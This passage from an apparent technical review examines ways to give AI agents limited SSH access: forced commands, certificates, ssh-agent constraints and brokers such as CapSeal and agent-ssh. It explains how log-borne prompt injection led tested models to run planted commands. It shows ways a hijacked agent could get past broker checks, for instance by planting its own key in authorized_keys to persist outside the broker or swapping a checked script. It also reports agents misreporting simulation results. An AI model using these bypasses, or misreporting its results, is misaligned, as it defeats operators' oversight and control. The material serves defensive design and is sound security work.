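The agent now sends only the word "errors" or "access". The injected string matches neither, so the script refuses it. The script needs no quoting rules for the agent's text because that text never becomes part of a command. On this server, the forced command limits P, the set of actions the key itself allows, to reading either of two logs, so a thief with a copy of the key could do nothing else there.

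That line includes "restrict" because a forced command alone leaves other SSH features available, such as port forwarding, which lets the client use the server as a relay to other machines on its network. According to OpenBSD, "restrict" turns off forwarding of ports, graphical windows and the SSH authentication agent, as well as terminal allocation and a per-user startup script, and it will also cover any restrictions that later versions add. Other options limit the addresses from which the key works or set a date after which the server rejects it.

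The fixed program can undo the protection if it treats the client's text as code. In the comments on a Kudelski Security blog post (2013), one reader asked how to let a key update only certain folders, and worried that the folder name in SSH_ORIGINAL_COMMAND could contain an injection. Another recommended quoting the variable and comparing it with a list of permitted folders. A POSIX shell divides a line into commands before it fills in variables, so a semicolon inside the variable doesn't start a new command unless the script passes the text to a second shell or to "eval", which runs text as code. The list is still necessary because a folder name such as "../.." can lead outside the permitted folders without a semicolon.

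An agent that can write files in the account's home directory may be able to edit authorized_keys and delete its own restrictions. The administrator can instead use ForceCommand, a setting in the server's main configuration, which an ordinary account can't change. *sshd_config(5)* documents that ForceCommand can apply to selected users or addresses, and that one value permits only file transfer. The same manual warns that some environment variables can help a client escape a restricted account. By default, the server accepts only the terminal type variable from the client.

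These settings depend on correct code in the server. DisableForwarding should turn off every kind of forwarding, but it failed to turn off the forwarding of graphical windows until OpenSSH's *release 10.0*. In August 2026, the developers announced in the notes for *release 10.5* that they would publish releases more often because AI tools were finding security bugs that other researchers later found independently. They concluded that attackers could probably find them too.

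### Certificates that contain a command

Forced commands in authorized_keys require someone to edit a file on every server. An SSH certificate puts the restriction in the credential instead. A certification authority that the servers trust signs a certificate containing the user's public key and a set of limits. Red Hat's *Signing an SSH Certificate Using a PKCS#11 Token* lists limits on session features, source addresses and the command that can be run.

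The mailing-list message *SSH certificate and serverside ForceCommand* describes a setup that had to store certificates valid for ten days. Each certificate contained one download command, so that a thief could run only that command. A ForceCommand program on the server was also supposed to check the command, in case someone issued a rogue certificate. But the client had requested no command, because the certificate already contained one, so SSH_ORIGINAL_COMMAND was empty and the program had nothing to check. If the authorized_keys line and the certificate both specify a command, however, the server accepts the certificate only when the two commands are identical.

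A broker could issue such certificates with lifetimes of a few minutes, much as Hartman's draft recommends short-lived tokens for web services. The AI agent would log in directly, but the server would run only the command specified in the certificate. A stolen certificate, unlike a stolen bearer token, is useless without the matching private key. But the broker would not see the output, and it would have to know the exact command in advance or trust a program on the server to interpret the agent's request.

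### Restricted shells

Some programs allow a small set of related commands instead of a single one. An administrator can set such a program as a key's forced command or, in some cases, as an account's login shell.

| Program | What it permits |
|---|---|
| git-shell | The server-side commands that Git needs to fetch and push code |
| rrsync | File synchronisation with rsync, inside one directory |
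| ssh-dummy-shell | File transfer only |
| remctl-shell | Commands that the administrator lists in a configuration file |

The first two come with Git and rsync. The others are described in the manuals for SSH Communications Security's *ssh-dummy-shell* and Debian's *remctl-shell*. According to Debian's manual, remctl-shell runs only one command per SSH connection, which makes it slower than a design that keeps the connection open.

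A restricted shell is only as restrictive as the programs it starts. In 2017, Git's developers fixed a flaw in git-shell (CVE-2017-8386). A user could supply a repository name that began with a dash, which the permitted Git command interpreted as an option. This could open a help page in a text viewer, and the user could start an ordinary shell from the viewer. The developers changed git-shell to reject repository names that begin with a dash. Git-shell had correctly recognised the command as one it allowed, and the name was already a single argument, so better quoting would not have helped. A list of permitted commands for an AI agent has the same problem, because many common tools have options that run other programs or write files.

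### Borrowing a key through ssh-agent

OpenSSH's authentication agent, ssh-agent, is the signing oracle described earlier. It keeps private keys in memory so that users don't have to type a passphrase for every login, and other programs send it signing requests through a socket.

Agent forwarding extends that socket to another machine. A developer might log in to a build server and from there fetch code from a second server, using a key that stays on the developer's laptop. The build server passes each signing request back over the SSH connection. OpenBSD warns that anyone on the remote machine who can bypass the socket's file permissions can also send signing requests to the agent, and suggests a jump host as a safer alternative. With a jump host, the laptop performs both logins and the intermediate server only relays encrypted traffic.

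An AI agent on the laptop can do the same thing without forwarding. If it runs under the developer's account, it can normally reach the socket directly and log in wherever the keys work. OpenSSH's *release 10.1* made this harder for some sandboxed programs by moving the socket out of /tmp, a shared directory for temporary files that many sandboxes leave accessible. A program that can read the user's home directory can still find the socket.

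In *SSH agent restriction* (2022), OpenSSH developer Miller calls ssh-agent a frequently exploited target. Users could already set keys to expire or require a click for each signature, but few did. The confirmation window couldn't show which server the login was for, so an attacker could wait until the user expected a request and then send their own.

### Destination constraints

OpenSSH 8.9 added limits on where ssh-agent may use a key. A user sets them when loading the key, as in this example based on one of Miller's:

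```
ssh-add -h "deploy@web1.example.org" \
        -h "jump.example.org" \
        -h "jump.example.org>backup@db1.example.org" \
        ~/.ssh/id_ed25519
```

The key now allows logins from the laptop to web1 as the user "deploy" and to jump as any user. It also allows logins through jump to db1 as "backup", but not through jump to web1, because no rule lists that path.

The ssh-add program converts each host name to the host keys on file and gives them to ssh-agent along with the private key. When the SSH client connects to ssh-agent, it first sends the server's host key, the session identifier, and the server's signature over that identifier. The signature proves which server is at the other end of the session. The client then asks ssh-agent to sign the login request, which contains the account name and, in an extended form introduced in OpenSSH 8.9, the server's host key. ssh-agent compares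 all of this with the rules to decide whether to sign. It also refuses to record the same session identifier twice on one connection, according to OpenSSH's *PROTOCOL.agent*.

Miller is much more confident about the final destination than about the path. An attacker can't forge the destination, because the signature is tied to that server's host key. But if the user forwards ssh-agent to a compromised machine, the attacker can use the key from there for every destination the rules allow through that machine, and can pass this access to other machines without ssh-agent detecting it. Miller therefore describes a constraint as a delegation to a host that is "only slightly more trustworthy than the delegate".

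Constrained keys have practical limits too. The user's machine must have the right host keys on file when the user loads the key. A message in *Please help test recent changes* explains that a wildcard such as "*.prod.example.com" expands at that moment to the matching servers already on file, so it won't cover a server that the company adds later. Logins through another machine require updated software on the destination server. LWN reported that the login fails with older software rather than going through unrestricted. Constrained keys can sign only SSH logins, so they can't sign Git commits.

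Tenable's *CVE-2023-51384* (2023) records that when a hardware token supplied several keys at once, ssh-agent applied some destination constraints only to the first key. OpenSSH 9.6 fixed this.

### Signing a login compared with running a command

CapSeal's broker runs SSH commands itself because Jin and colleagues argue that a signing oracle isolates the key less well and that its security depends on forwarding constraints that are "difficult to enforce statefully". They did not compare the two approaches experimentally.

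Their argument is right about an ordinary ssh-agent, which signs for any server and account that accept its keys, but it is weaker against a constrained key. The forwarding path is the hard part to enforce, and an AI agent on the same machine as ssh-agent doesn't need forwarding. The constraints on the final server and account are cryptographic and don't rely on the AI agent's cooperation.

A better argument for the broker is that the signature covers only the login. The client sends its commands afterwards, over an encrypted connection that ssh-agent can't inspect. One signature can therefore allow any number of commands, and the server's default settings permit up to ten open sessions at once per connection. Limiting the number of signatures or letting the key expire would not limit the commands sent over a connection that is already open. A broker that runs the commands can compare each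 one with a template, as CapSeal does, and can count them and limit their output.

| Control | Limits the server and account | Limits the command | Still applies if the private key leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ssh-agent | No | No | No |
| ssh-agent with destination constraints | Yes | No | No |
| Forced command on the server | Only where the administrator sets it | Yes | Yes |
| Broker that runs the command | Yes | Yes | No |

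Destination constraints exist only in ssh-agent's memory, so they don't restrict an AI agent that finds another copy of the key. A broker's rules have the same limitation.

A company that controls the server can combine a constrained key with a forced command to limit which server, account and command an AI agent can use, without a broker. It would have to change the program that the forced command runs or issue a new certificate whenever the task changed, and neither control counts commands. On a server that someone else runs, the company may not be able to set a forced command. The broker's rules still work there because they require no changes to the server.

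Jin and colleagues acknowledge that people who rely on agent forwarding would have to change how they work. Git and rsync, for instance, start an SSH connection themselves and exchange data with a remote program while it runs. A broker that returns only a command's output can't support that exchange, but both tools work unchanged with a constrained key in ssh-agent.

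## CapSeal: SSH commands run by the broker

CapSeal uses the same sessions and capability handles for SSH commands as for HTTP requests, but the agent never connects to the server. The agent proposes a command, and the broker logs in with its own key, runs the command and returns the output.

### From request to output

A command goes through five steps:

1. The agent asks for a handle of the type SshExec. It names a stored key, a server, an account on that server and limits on the command.
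2. The policy engine grants the request, denies it or demands further approval.
3. The agent submits the handle with a command. The broker compares the server, account, command and number of arguments with the grant.
4. The broker connects and compares the server's host key with the pinned key, meaning the one recorded in the grant. If they match, it logs in with forwarding turned off.
5. The broker runs the command and returns the output, up to a maximum size.

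Jin and colleagues print one request for such a handle, taken from an experiment in Docker containers.

| Limit | Value in the printed request | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Server | `sshd` | Stops the agent from using the key on other servers |
| Account | `capseal` | Stops the agent from logging in as, say, an administrator |
| Command prefix | `ssh`, `-i` | Stops the agent from running other programs |
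| Arguments | At most 3 | Limits extra options and file names |
| Forwarding | No field; the broker forbids it | Stops the agent from reaching other machines through the server |
| Host key pin | `ssh-ed25519` | Detects an impostor server |
| Output | At most 2,048 bytes | Stops the agent from reading a large file in one call |

The argument limit works only if the broker quotes each argument. Otherwise the remote shell may run part of an argument as a second command, as in the earlier log-file example. Jin and colleagues don't describe any quoting.

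An impostor server could not steal the private key, because SSH never sends it. However, the impostor would receive the command and could return false output, which the agent would take for the real server's state.

The output limit doesn't restrict what a command does. A command that deletes a directory may print nothing. The limit also doesn't protect short secrets, since an unencrypted Ed25519 private key file is only about 400 bytes.

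### The prefix and the pin

Two values in the printed request don't seem to do what the design requires. One is the prefix, `ssh -i`, which starts the SSH client. In the usage line of OpenBSD's manual, a key file follows `-i`, and the server and remote command come after it. The prefix therefore identifies the client program but doesn't specify the action on the server.

Its effect depends on what the broker compares it with. If that is the command line that starts the broker's own SSH client, every remote command passes, because those command lines all begin the same way. The three arguments could then be the key file, the server and any text for the remote shell.

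If the broker compares the prefix with the command for the remote server, the agent may start another SSH client on that server. The client's ProxyCommand option names a program to run to make the connection. By submitting three arguments (a key file name, this option and a made-up destination), the agent could run any program available to the account. If the limit of three includes the two words of the prefix, the agent can add only one argument, and the command fails because the client has no destination.

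The pin has a similar problem. *Ed25519 and Ed448 Public Key Algorithms for the Secure Shell (SSH) Protocol* (Harris and Velvindron, 2020) defines "ssh-ed25519" as the name of an algorithm, and the key itself is a separate 32-byte value. According to OpenBSD, a line in OpenSSH's file of known servers contains both a key type and the encoded key. The printed pin contains only the type. If the broker checks only the type, it will accept any server with an Ed25519 host key, and OpenSSH servers look for one by default. If it compares the pin with the complete key, it will reject every server.

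This reading is based on one printed example, and the code may do more. Jin and colleagues present the request as the exact "shape" their adapter uses, so some values may be placeholders. The design they describe requires an approved command template and a cryptographic comparison of host keys, and different values in the request could provide both.

For comparison, naoto256's *ssh-mcp*, an SSH tool for Claude Code, documents a pin that contains the complete public key and must match byte for byte. *ssh-mcp-rs 3.0.3*, a separate tool with a similar name, by default records whatever key a server presents on the first connection and rejects later changes. This is convenient, but an attacker who intercepts the first connection becomes the trusted server.

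A complete pin also has to come from a trustworthy source. In CapSeal's example, the agent proposes the pin as part of its request. A hijacked agent could propose the key of an attacker's server, and if the attacker also controls the network, they could redirect the connection there. The policy engine therefore has to compare the proposed pin with one the operator supplied. naoto256 also lets an agent propose a new server and its key, but the entry stays disabled until the user edits a file by hand.

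The agent's request in the CapSeal example also sets further approval to "None" and contains no expiry time or call quota. The broker enforces both limits, so their values must come from the policy or from defaults.

### A template for reading a service log

A useful template can be quite narrow. Suppose an agent helps to maintain a website and needs to read recent log entries from two services. On most Linux systems, a program called systemd manages services and collects their logs, and the command journalctl prints them. The operator could write this template:

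```
journalctl --no-pager --reverse --unit={service} --lines={n}
```

The agent supplies only the values in braces. The manual page *journalctl(1)* shows why each needs a rule.

| Part | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `--no-pager` | Fixed | By default, journalctl opens a text viewer, which may be able to start other programs |
| `--reverse` | Fixed | Prints the newest entries first |
| `{service}` | `api.service` or `nginx.service` | The option accepts patterns, so `*` would select every service |
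| `{n}` | A whole number from 1 to 50 | The value `all` would remove the limit |
| Anything else | Refused | Other options can reveal more data or delete logs |

The fixed order matters because of the output limit. Without `--reverse`, journalctl prints the oldest of the selected entries first. If the broker keeps only the first 2,048 bytes, it may cut off the newest entries, which are often the ones the agent needs.

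The template permits 2 × 50 = 100 commands, all of which only read logs. The operator can therefore list everything the agent can do with this grant, which would be impossible if the agent could supply free text.

Quoting alone would not provide this limit. *agent-ssh* (aibunny) describes an SSH broker that has a similar log template and puts every value in single quotes, so the remote shell can't mistake part of a value for another command. But the documented rules for values only forbid control characters and limit length to 4,096 characters. An agent could supply `*` as the service and a date years in the past. The shell would pass the quoted asterisk to journalctl unchanged, and journalctl would print the entries of every service since that date.

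The fields in CapSeal's printed request can't express the template either, because they fix only the beginning of a command and the number of further arguments. Suppose the prefix were `journalctl -u`, with three arguments allowed. An agent could then submit:

```
journalctl -u api --rotate --vacuum-time=1s
```

The `--rotate` option closes the current log files and archives them, and `--vacuum-time=1s` deletes archived files more than a second old. If the account has administrator rights, this can erase most of the machine's log. An operator could instead put the whole command in the prefix and allow no further arguments. This would require a separate grant for each service and fix the number of lines, which is a small loss for this task.

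The account on the server should also have few rights. *journalctl(1)* lists three groups whose members can read all logs. Two of them traditionally have other privileges, so the third, `systemd-journal`, is the best choice. Its members can still read the logs of every service, so only the broker limits access to two services unless a forced command on the server does too.

### What a hijacked agent can still do with the log

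Reading logs can be harmful because they may contain secrets. Suppose one of the two services logs every password-reset link it sends. An attacker could request a reset for a customer's account and use prompt injection to make the agent read the log and pass on the link through another tool. A broker can search the output for secrets it stores, as *safehell 0.3.0*, another SSH broker, does with its passwords. This search would miss the reset link because the broker doesn't store it, so the service should not log the link.

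The agent can also repeat the call. Log entries like those in aibunny's example are about 50 characters long, so one call with a 2,048-byte limit can return nearly 40 of them, and a hundred calls can return up to 204,800 bytes. Calls in quick succession would return mostly the same entries, because the template always starts with the newest. But an agent that calls once a minute could follow a quiet service's log almost completely until it used up its quota.

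Log entries can contain a prompt injection. Web servers usually record the URL of each request, and *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) points out that attackers can therefore put text in a log by sending traffic. In one of its examples, a request contained both an SQL injection attack and a forged note that marked the end of the log and classified the traffic as benign. When OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini was asked for a summary, it described the traffic as routine. An injection like this can do harm without triggering any command if a person trusts the summary.

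*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested whether such text could also make debugging agents run commands. It placed 32 malicious entries, many disguised as repair instructions, in cloud logs and related records, and tested each of eight models five times on every entry. The models had tools for running commands, but the test software only recorded the commands.

| Model | Ran the planted command | Did so when told not to execute fixes |
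|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% |

These are five of the eight models, and newer ones may do better than those Shah tested in April 2026. The 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 covers only exact copies of the planted command. In 19.4% of attempts, the model ran some other command that the test classified as dangerous. Llama also ran dangerous commands in 44% of trials on harmless logs, so an agent with too much freedom can do damage without an attacker.

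Shah concludes that a debugging agent that can only read logs and describe resources can't run an attacker's code, whatever the logs contain. This supports using a narrow template, but the conclusion holds only if the agent has no other way to run commands. A coding agent usually has a shell on its own machine, so it could read a planted instruction through CapSeal and carry it out there without another request to the broker.

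A broker could try to filter the logs before returning them, but existing filters did badly in the same test. Microsoft's filter detected one of the 32 entries and Google's detected none, although both recognised the same text without the surrounding log format. Even with a perfect filter, an attacker could hide an entry from the agent by making the service log 50 harmless ones after it, because the template returns at most 50 lines.

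### Programs that can start other programs

The log template is safe to list in full because journalctl, with these options, does only one thing. That isn't true of interpreters, which run code that the user supplies, or of editors and many ordinary tools.

| Command with free arguments | How it can run something else |
|---|---|
| `python3` | `-c` runs code given on the command line |
| `vim` | `-c` runs editor commands, which can call the shell |
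| `find` | `-exec` starts another program for each file found |
| `tar` | `--checkpoint-action` can start another program while it works |

A template that permits any of these with free arguments gives the agent nearly everything the account can do. Quoting doesn't prevent this, just as it would not have helped git-shell. The broker still hides the key, counts the calls and limits the output, but the approved program name is no longer much help in predicting what will happen.

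The remote machine can control this better than the broker can. Sudo, a tool that lets Unix users run selected commands as another user, has a feature that intercepts commands started by a permitted program (Sudo, 2021). An administrator can allow a shell, for example, and forbid particular commands inside it. But with no further restrictions set, the feature prevented `vipw`, which edits the system's list of accounts, from opening its editor.

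CapSeal's broker runs on the agent's machine and can inspect only the command it sends and the output it receives, not the programs that the command starts on the server. An operator can set all the risky arguments in advance, as in `find /var/log/site -name "*.log"`, or put a small script on the server and permit only that script.

### What broker-run commands rule out

A narrow template excludes many ordinary uses of SSH, and some would remain unavailable even with a broad one.

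CapSeal accepts a complete command and returns its output, so an agent can't send input to a program while it runs. This rules out interactive sessions, such as opening a database prompt, inspecting a table and then deciding what to type next. Long-running commands are also awkward because the agent has to wait for the result. *ssh-mcp-rs 3.0.3* handles them by starting a background job and giving the agent an identifier to check on it. A broker with fixed templates could do the same, but it would have to track jobs and stop those that exceed a limit.

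Pipes send one program's output to another. An administrator might use them to search a log for timeouts, sort the results and count how many came from each address. A template that restricts every argument can't accept an arbitrary pipe, because a pipe adds commands. The operator could write the whole sequence into a script, but then the agent could run only that analysis.

naoto256's tool restores part of this function without a remote pipe. The agent can request the first or last lines of a result, or the lines that contain some text, and the tool applies these steps itself. It also keeps the full output of recent calls so that the agent can search it again. This would be especially useful with a small output limit. In CapSeal's example, a relevant line beyond the first 2,048 bytes would be lost unless the remote command filtered the log first.

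Port forwarding would let an agent use its local tools to inspect a database that accepts connections only from the web server. CapSeal forbids port forwarding, and the broker's command checks would not cover traffic inside the forwarded connection.

File copying has a similar difficulty, since programs such as scp and sftp exchange data in both directions. An agent could print a file as Base64 text if a template allowed it, but each 2,048-byte response would hold only 1,536 bytes of the original. A one-megabyte file would take about 650 calls, and the template would also have to let the agent choose which part to print each time. naoto256 instead provides separate tools for copying. One mirrors a directory and deletes destination files that are missing from the source, so a broker that restores file copying also needs rules for which files the agent may overwrite or delete.

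Git over SSH also fails because it needs a two-way exchange. The blog post *Giving coding agents ssh access without disclosing secrets* recommends giving the coding agent access to ssh-agent for this kind of work. Stopping ssh-agent then prevents the coding agent from making new logins. Other programs under the same user account can also request signatures, so the post suggests a sandbox with its own ssh-agent and, for repositories, read-only deploy keys. With such a key, the Git provider enforces read-only access, which CapSeal's command templates can't do.

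Diagnosis is the hardest function to replace, because each command depends on the last result. Suppose the website stops accepting uploads and the log shows that the disk is full. The agent then needs to find which disk is full, then which directory has grown, and perhaps which program still holds a deleted file open. An operator who expected only software errors may have approved just the log template. In that case, the agent can report the message and ask for help, but it can't continue the diagnosis. Adding templates after each incident helps only with similar faults.

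aibunny's broker offers an exception for such cases. If the operator enables it for a server, an agent with an approval reference can open a session and run any command through the broker's connection. In the documented example, the session lasts at most five minutes. The agent still doesn't receive the key, but the templates no longer apply, so B, the set of actions the broker allows, grows to everything the account can do. The approval is also weak in the documented release, which records the reference without cryptographically validating it. A hijacked agent might be able to invent one.

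### The authors' defence

Jin and colleagues accept that their design trades compatibility for "a cleaner security boundary". They consider this acceptable in a research prototype because the agent can't use a socket connected to a secret as a source of ambient authority. Ambient authority is power a program has simply because of where it runs, without asking for a particular action.

The argument justifies withholding the socket, but whether the remaining commands are harmless and sufficient depends on the templates. The operator can foresee the commands needed for routine checks, such as reading two logs, so the agent loses little there. But an agent that investigates unfamiliar faults may need commands the operator didn't foresee, and the restriction then removes much of the reason for giving it SSH access.

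## Two SSH gates that leave the agent more freedom

CapSeal's fixed command templates block any command the operator didn't foresee. Two other designs from 2026 permit more. A gate for supercomputers lets the agent write an ordinary ssh command and then parses it. agent-ssh, the open-source broker whose log template appeared earlier, uses templates by default but has a raw mode for other commands.

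### Sharing the operator's login

*A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents on MPI and Batch-Scheduled HPC* (Metere, 2026) describes Enclawed, a security runtime for agents that run simulations on supercomputers. A supercomputer consists of many computers, called nodes. People normally log in to a login node over SSH and submit jobs to a scheduler, a program that decides when and on which nodes each job runs. Slurm is a widely used scheduler, and `sbatch` is its command for submitting a job. Many laboratories allow access only through SSH and require two-factor authentication, which an agent can't complete by itself.

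The operator therefore logs in once by hand, and OpenSSH keeps the connection open. Its ControlMaster setting, described in an old copy of the client manual (Android's *ssh config.0*), lets later ssh commands start sessions over the same connection through a local socket. The agent can then write `ssh login1 sbatch /p/stage/job.sh` without seeing a password prompt. If the connection ends, the operator has to log in again.

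The agent never handles the password or the second factor, but any program that can open the socket can start a session on the cluster. CapSeal's design avoids this kind of ambient authority. Here, the main barrier is a launch gate on the tool the agent uses to run commands. The gate checks each command against the site's policy and either allows or refuses it, without editing it. Metere leaves Enclawed's other controls to handle launches that bypass this tool.

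### Hosts and options

The gate accepts only servers, including jump hosts, that are on the policy's list. It also refuses every ssh option that would change where a command runs or what the connection carries.

| Refused option | What an agent could do with it |
|---|---|
| Port forwarding or a tunnel | Send traffic to other machines that the gate can't inspect |
| Authentication agent forwarding | Let programs on the cluster request signatures from the operator's keys |
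| Proxy command or local command | Run a program on the operator's computer |
| Alternative configuration file | Give the approved name `login1` a different address |
| Chosen port | Connect to a different SSH server on an approved machine |
| Control operations | Add forwarding to the connection that is already open |

Many of these settings can also be changed with `-o`, which sets any client option by name. According to the OpenBSD Handbook's *SSH_CONFIG(5)*, ssh uses the first value it finds for each setting and checks the command line before the configuration files. An agent's `-o` setting would therefore override the operator's. The gate permits only a short list of `-o` options, and the agent can make host-key checking stricter but not looser.

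The user's normal SSH configuration file remains a weak point. The gate checks the command text against the policy, but ssh also reads `~/.ssh/config`, where a single line can make it start a local program. The operator has to prevent the agent from writing to that file.

### Checking the remote command

The gate checks a remote command by the same rules as a local one. It splits the command line into individual commands and looks inside wrappers such as `env`, `timeout` and `sh -c`. For each launch, it identifies the program, the number of nodes and processes, the time limit and the account to be charged. It compares these with the policy, which can also set a total budget in node-hours.

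The gate rejects any command it can't fully interpret. For example, it rejects `sbatch --nodes=$N job.sh` because it can't determine the value of N. It also rejects commands with unknown options, unclosed quotes, or changes to PATH, the list of directories the shell searches for programs.

A batch script is harder to check because the command that submits it contains only its name. The script is a text file of shell commands that can also set job options in lines beginning with `#SBATCH`. The gate reads those options and searches the script's body for further launches. But when the agent works from the operator's computer, the script that Slurm will run is on the cluster, where the gate can't read it.

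Metere's solution is a declared staging directory on the cluster with a mirror on the operator's computer. The gate accepts only an absolute path inside the staging directory and reads the matching local file. It also allows files to be copied only from the local staging directory to the remote one, unless the policy permits copying files back.

A relative path could refer to a different file, because ssh starts in a remote home directory unknown to the gate. According to SchedMD's official manual, *sbatch*, a bare script name refers to a file in the current directory or, if there is none, to one found through PATH. Metere found a related bug in how the gate handled local launches. With `cd /tmp && sbatch job.sh`, the gate read one file while the scheduler would have run another. The gate now refuses relative script paths after a change of directory.

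The mirror can still differ from the original. Suppose a hijacked agent copies a harmful script to the cluster, replaces the local copy with a harmless one and then submits the job. The gate would approve the harmless script, and Slurm would run the harmful one. Metere doesn't describe comparing the two files before submission. A broker could avoid this by sending the text it checked straight to `sbatch`, which reads a script from standard input if the command names no file.

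### What the tests covered

Metere tested the gate with 16 agents that used an 8-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4. Each had to run LAMMPS, a molecular simulation program, and report the pressure of a fluid at an assigned temperature. The policy let them run only LAMMPS, and only on one process. Two agents read site notes containing a planted order, and two others had the same order in their task prompt. The order was to start a 64-process job and submit an `sbatch` job that would archive the home directory.

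Across five runs, the attacked agents attempted 24 planted launches. The gate denied all 24 and allowed all 108 legitimate launches.

The planted jobs were easy to recognise because the policy allowed one process and no Slurm jobs. The orders were fixed text, so no attacker adapted them after a refusal. The agents launched their jobs locally, so the experiment didn't test the SSH rules. A separate SSH experiment tested the operator's connection to the runtime, with the ssh client replaced by a stand-in that ran the remote command on the same machine. The evidence for the agent's SSH rules comes from software tests of individual cases, including every refused option.

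During development, the parser refused a legitimate option that one of the experiments needed for the program that starts parallel jobs. More dangerously, it briefly read a request for two nodes with 32 processes each as a request for two processes instead of 64. Refusing unclear commands doesn't prevent this second kind of error, because the parser doesn't flag the command as unclear.

### Parsing a command compared with building one

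A parser must interpret a command exactly as the shell and the launched program will, even if an attacker wrote the command so that the parser would misread it. A template avoids most of this work because the broker writes the command and the agent supplies only a few values. The broker must still quote those values and check that each is acceptable.

In *CARE*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how well a parser can judge ordinary shell commands. Their checker converts each command to a standard form, scores its structure, purpose and file paths, and can pass doubtful cases to a language model. On a balanced set of harmful and harmless commands, it wrongly flagged 0.91% of the harmless ones. Its F1 score, which combines missed detections and false alarms, was 85.64%. If the two groups were equal in size, these figures imply that it caught about 76% of the harmful commands.

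That would be a useful filter for a coding agent that needs a general shell, but a weak limit on a valuable credential. Liu and colleagues present CARE as an addition to sandboxing. They cite a 2025 flaw in Claude Code, whose check for read-only commands failed to recognise some rewritten commands. The check in Metere's gate is easier because it compares launches with a list of permitted ones and doesn't have to recognise every harmful command.

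### agent-ssh: profiles and raw mode

aibunny calls each command template a profile, and the operator lists the profiles allowed on each server. Profiles for submitting and checking one simulation might look like this:

```toml
[profiles.submit]
template = "sbatch --nodes {{nodes}} /p/stage/relax.sh"

[profiles.queue]
template = "squeue --me"

[profiles.result]
template = "tail -n 50 /p/stage/relax.out"
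```

The agent can choose only the number of nodes. agent-ssh does not load templates that contain pipes, semicolons or other shell operators. But agent-ssh sets no numeric limits, so the agent could request 1,000 nodes and only Slurm's own limits would block the request.

The operator must also protect the configuration. agent-ssh's `--config` command-line option overrides the usual file, so an agent that runs the program directly could supply a file with its own profiles, much as an alternative ssh configuration could redirect an approved host name. The operator can prevent this by keeping the credentials in a separate account and using a wrapper that always loads the same file.

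In raw mode, the exception described earlier, a session opened with an approval reference accepts any command for up to five minutes. The broker still logs every command, but one of them could add an attacker's public key to the account's authorized_keys file unless the server prevents the account from changing its own login settings. The attacker could then keep logging in directly after the session ends, without using the broker's key or appearing in its log.

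The approval covers the whole session. *safehell 0.3.0* instead displays every remote command in a separate terminal before it can run. A person can then stop a harmful command, but they have to read each one, which would be tedious in a long investigation.

aibunny also supplies instructions that tell OpenAI's coding agent Codex to prefer profiles and to close raw sessions after use. These may help an honest agent avoid unnecessary risk. A hijacked agent can ignore them.

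### Passwords for old servers

agent-ssh normally logs in with short-lived SSH certificates. For servers that can't accept them, it has a password mode that requires an approval reference every time. The operating system's keychain stores the password, and a settings file contains only a reference to it. The broker looks up the password and gives it to ssh through a helper program, which keeps it out of the command line and the log.

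This protects the password only if the agent can't query the keychain itself. The broker looks the password up with standard commands, `security` on macOS and `secret-tool` on Linux. An agent with a shell under the same account might be able to read the password with the same command, depending on the keychain's permissions.

A password is also more exposed to an impostor server than a key is, because the client sends the actual password to the server. In certificate mode, the documented ssh command accepts an unknown host key on the first connection. If password mode does the same, an attacker who intercepts that connection could collect the password.

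### One batch job through three gates

In *LARA-HPC*, Dawson, Beal and colleagues (2026) used a fixed template for batch jobs on Fugaku, a supercomputer in Kobe, Japan. The template sets a two-hour time limit, the queue, the account to charge and the software environment. The agent chooses the number of nodes, processes and threads, along with a few settings of a prepared calculation. A Python library called remotemanager then writes the batch script, submits it and returns the results.

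The table follows an agent that has to submit a simulation and check on it. The agent-ssh column assumes the three profiles above, without raw mode.

| Part of the task | Supercomputer gate | agent-ssh profiles | Fugaku template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a new batch script | Yes | No | No |
| Choose the number of nodes | Up to the policy's limit | Yes, with no limit in the broker | Yes |
| Submit the job | From the staging directory | Only `relax.sh` | Only the prepared calculation |
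| Check the queue | Yes | Yes | The library does it |
| Read the result | If Enclawed's separate tool rules allow it | Last 50 lines | The library returns it |
| Cancel the job | If the policy allows it | No | No tool shown |

The supercomputer gate has the most to parse. It must correctly interpret the local command line, ssh's options, the remote command, `sbatch`'s options and the script. agent-ssh only has to fill in and quote the node count.

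The Fugaku template needs just as little parsing, but its values go into a shell script. If the thread count were the text `4; id` instead of a number, the script would run `id` as an extra command. The printed tool definition declares no types for its arguments, so other code must ensure they are numbers.

In raw mode, agent-ssh would allow every row of the table and would have nothing to parse.

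### The script decides what happens

Permission to run `sbatch` on a file lets the agent do whatever the file does. The script runs on the cluster with the user's account, so it can delete data or start other programs. According to a copy of the manual published by CSUC, a Catalan university computing consortium, `sbatch` also has a `--wrap` option that turns a command string into a script. A template such as `sbatch --wrap {{command}}` would give the agent almost as much freedom as raw mode, even with perfect quoting.

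A profile that names a fixed script is much safer, provided that the agent can't edit the script or any file the script uses. The operator can put these files in a directory that the agent's account can't write to. According to SchedMD, Slurm copies the batch script at submission but moves no other user files, so an agent could change an input file while the approved job waits in the queue.

Metere's gate limits which program runs but doesn't check its input. LAMMPS input files can include a `shell` command that runs operating-system commands, so an agent that can write one could use the approved program to run others.

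The input also determines whether the result is correct. In one of Metere's runs, 12 of the 16 agents used the input file's default settings and reported the result as if it were for their assigned temperature. In the best run, only 5 of the 16 reported a pressure within 1% of the value in their own log. The gate had correctly allowed every job that produced these errors. For important calculations, Metere advises sites to set the input files and parameters themselves, recompute results from the program's output, and run jobs under an account the agent can't use.

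But fixed inputs limit research. Dawson and colleagues found that each change of method required another prepared tool, so in their full system, language models write the code and the system validates it before the real calculation. One check is a dry run, in which the simulation program examines its input without doing the full calculation.

A dry run can catch an invalid setting before it wastes computing time, but it isn't a security check. In the printed example, the dry-run setting applies only to the simulation program. Other Python code in the same function would run normally, so a harmful line could take effect during the dry run. Generated code therefore needs a restricted account or a sandbox from the first dry run onward.

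## CapSeal and Corvic Security Vault under test

Jin and colleagues tested CapSeal against setups in which the agent held the key. Kenney and colleagues tested Corvic Security Vault, their own company's broker, which adds a key only to requests for one configured host. Both tests gave evidence that a broker can keep an API key from an agent. Neither measured how much misuse the broker prevents or how much useful work it blocks, so the best figures for these come from other systems.

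### CapSeal's six scenarios

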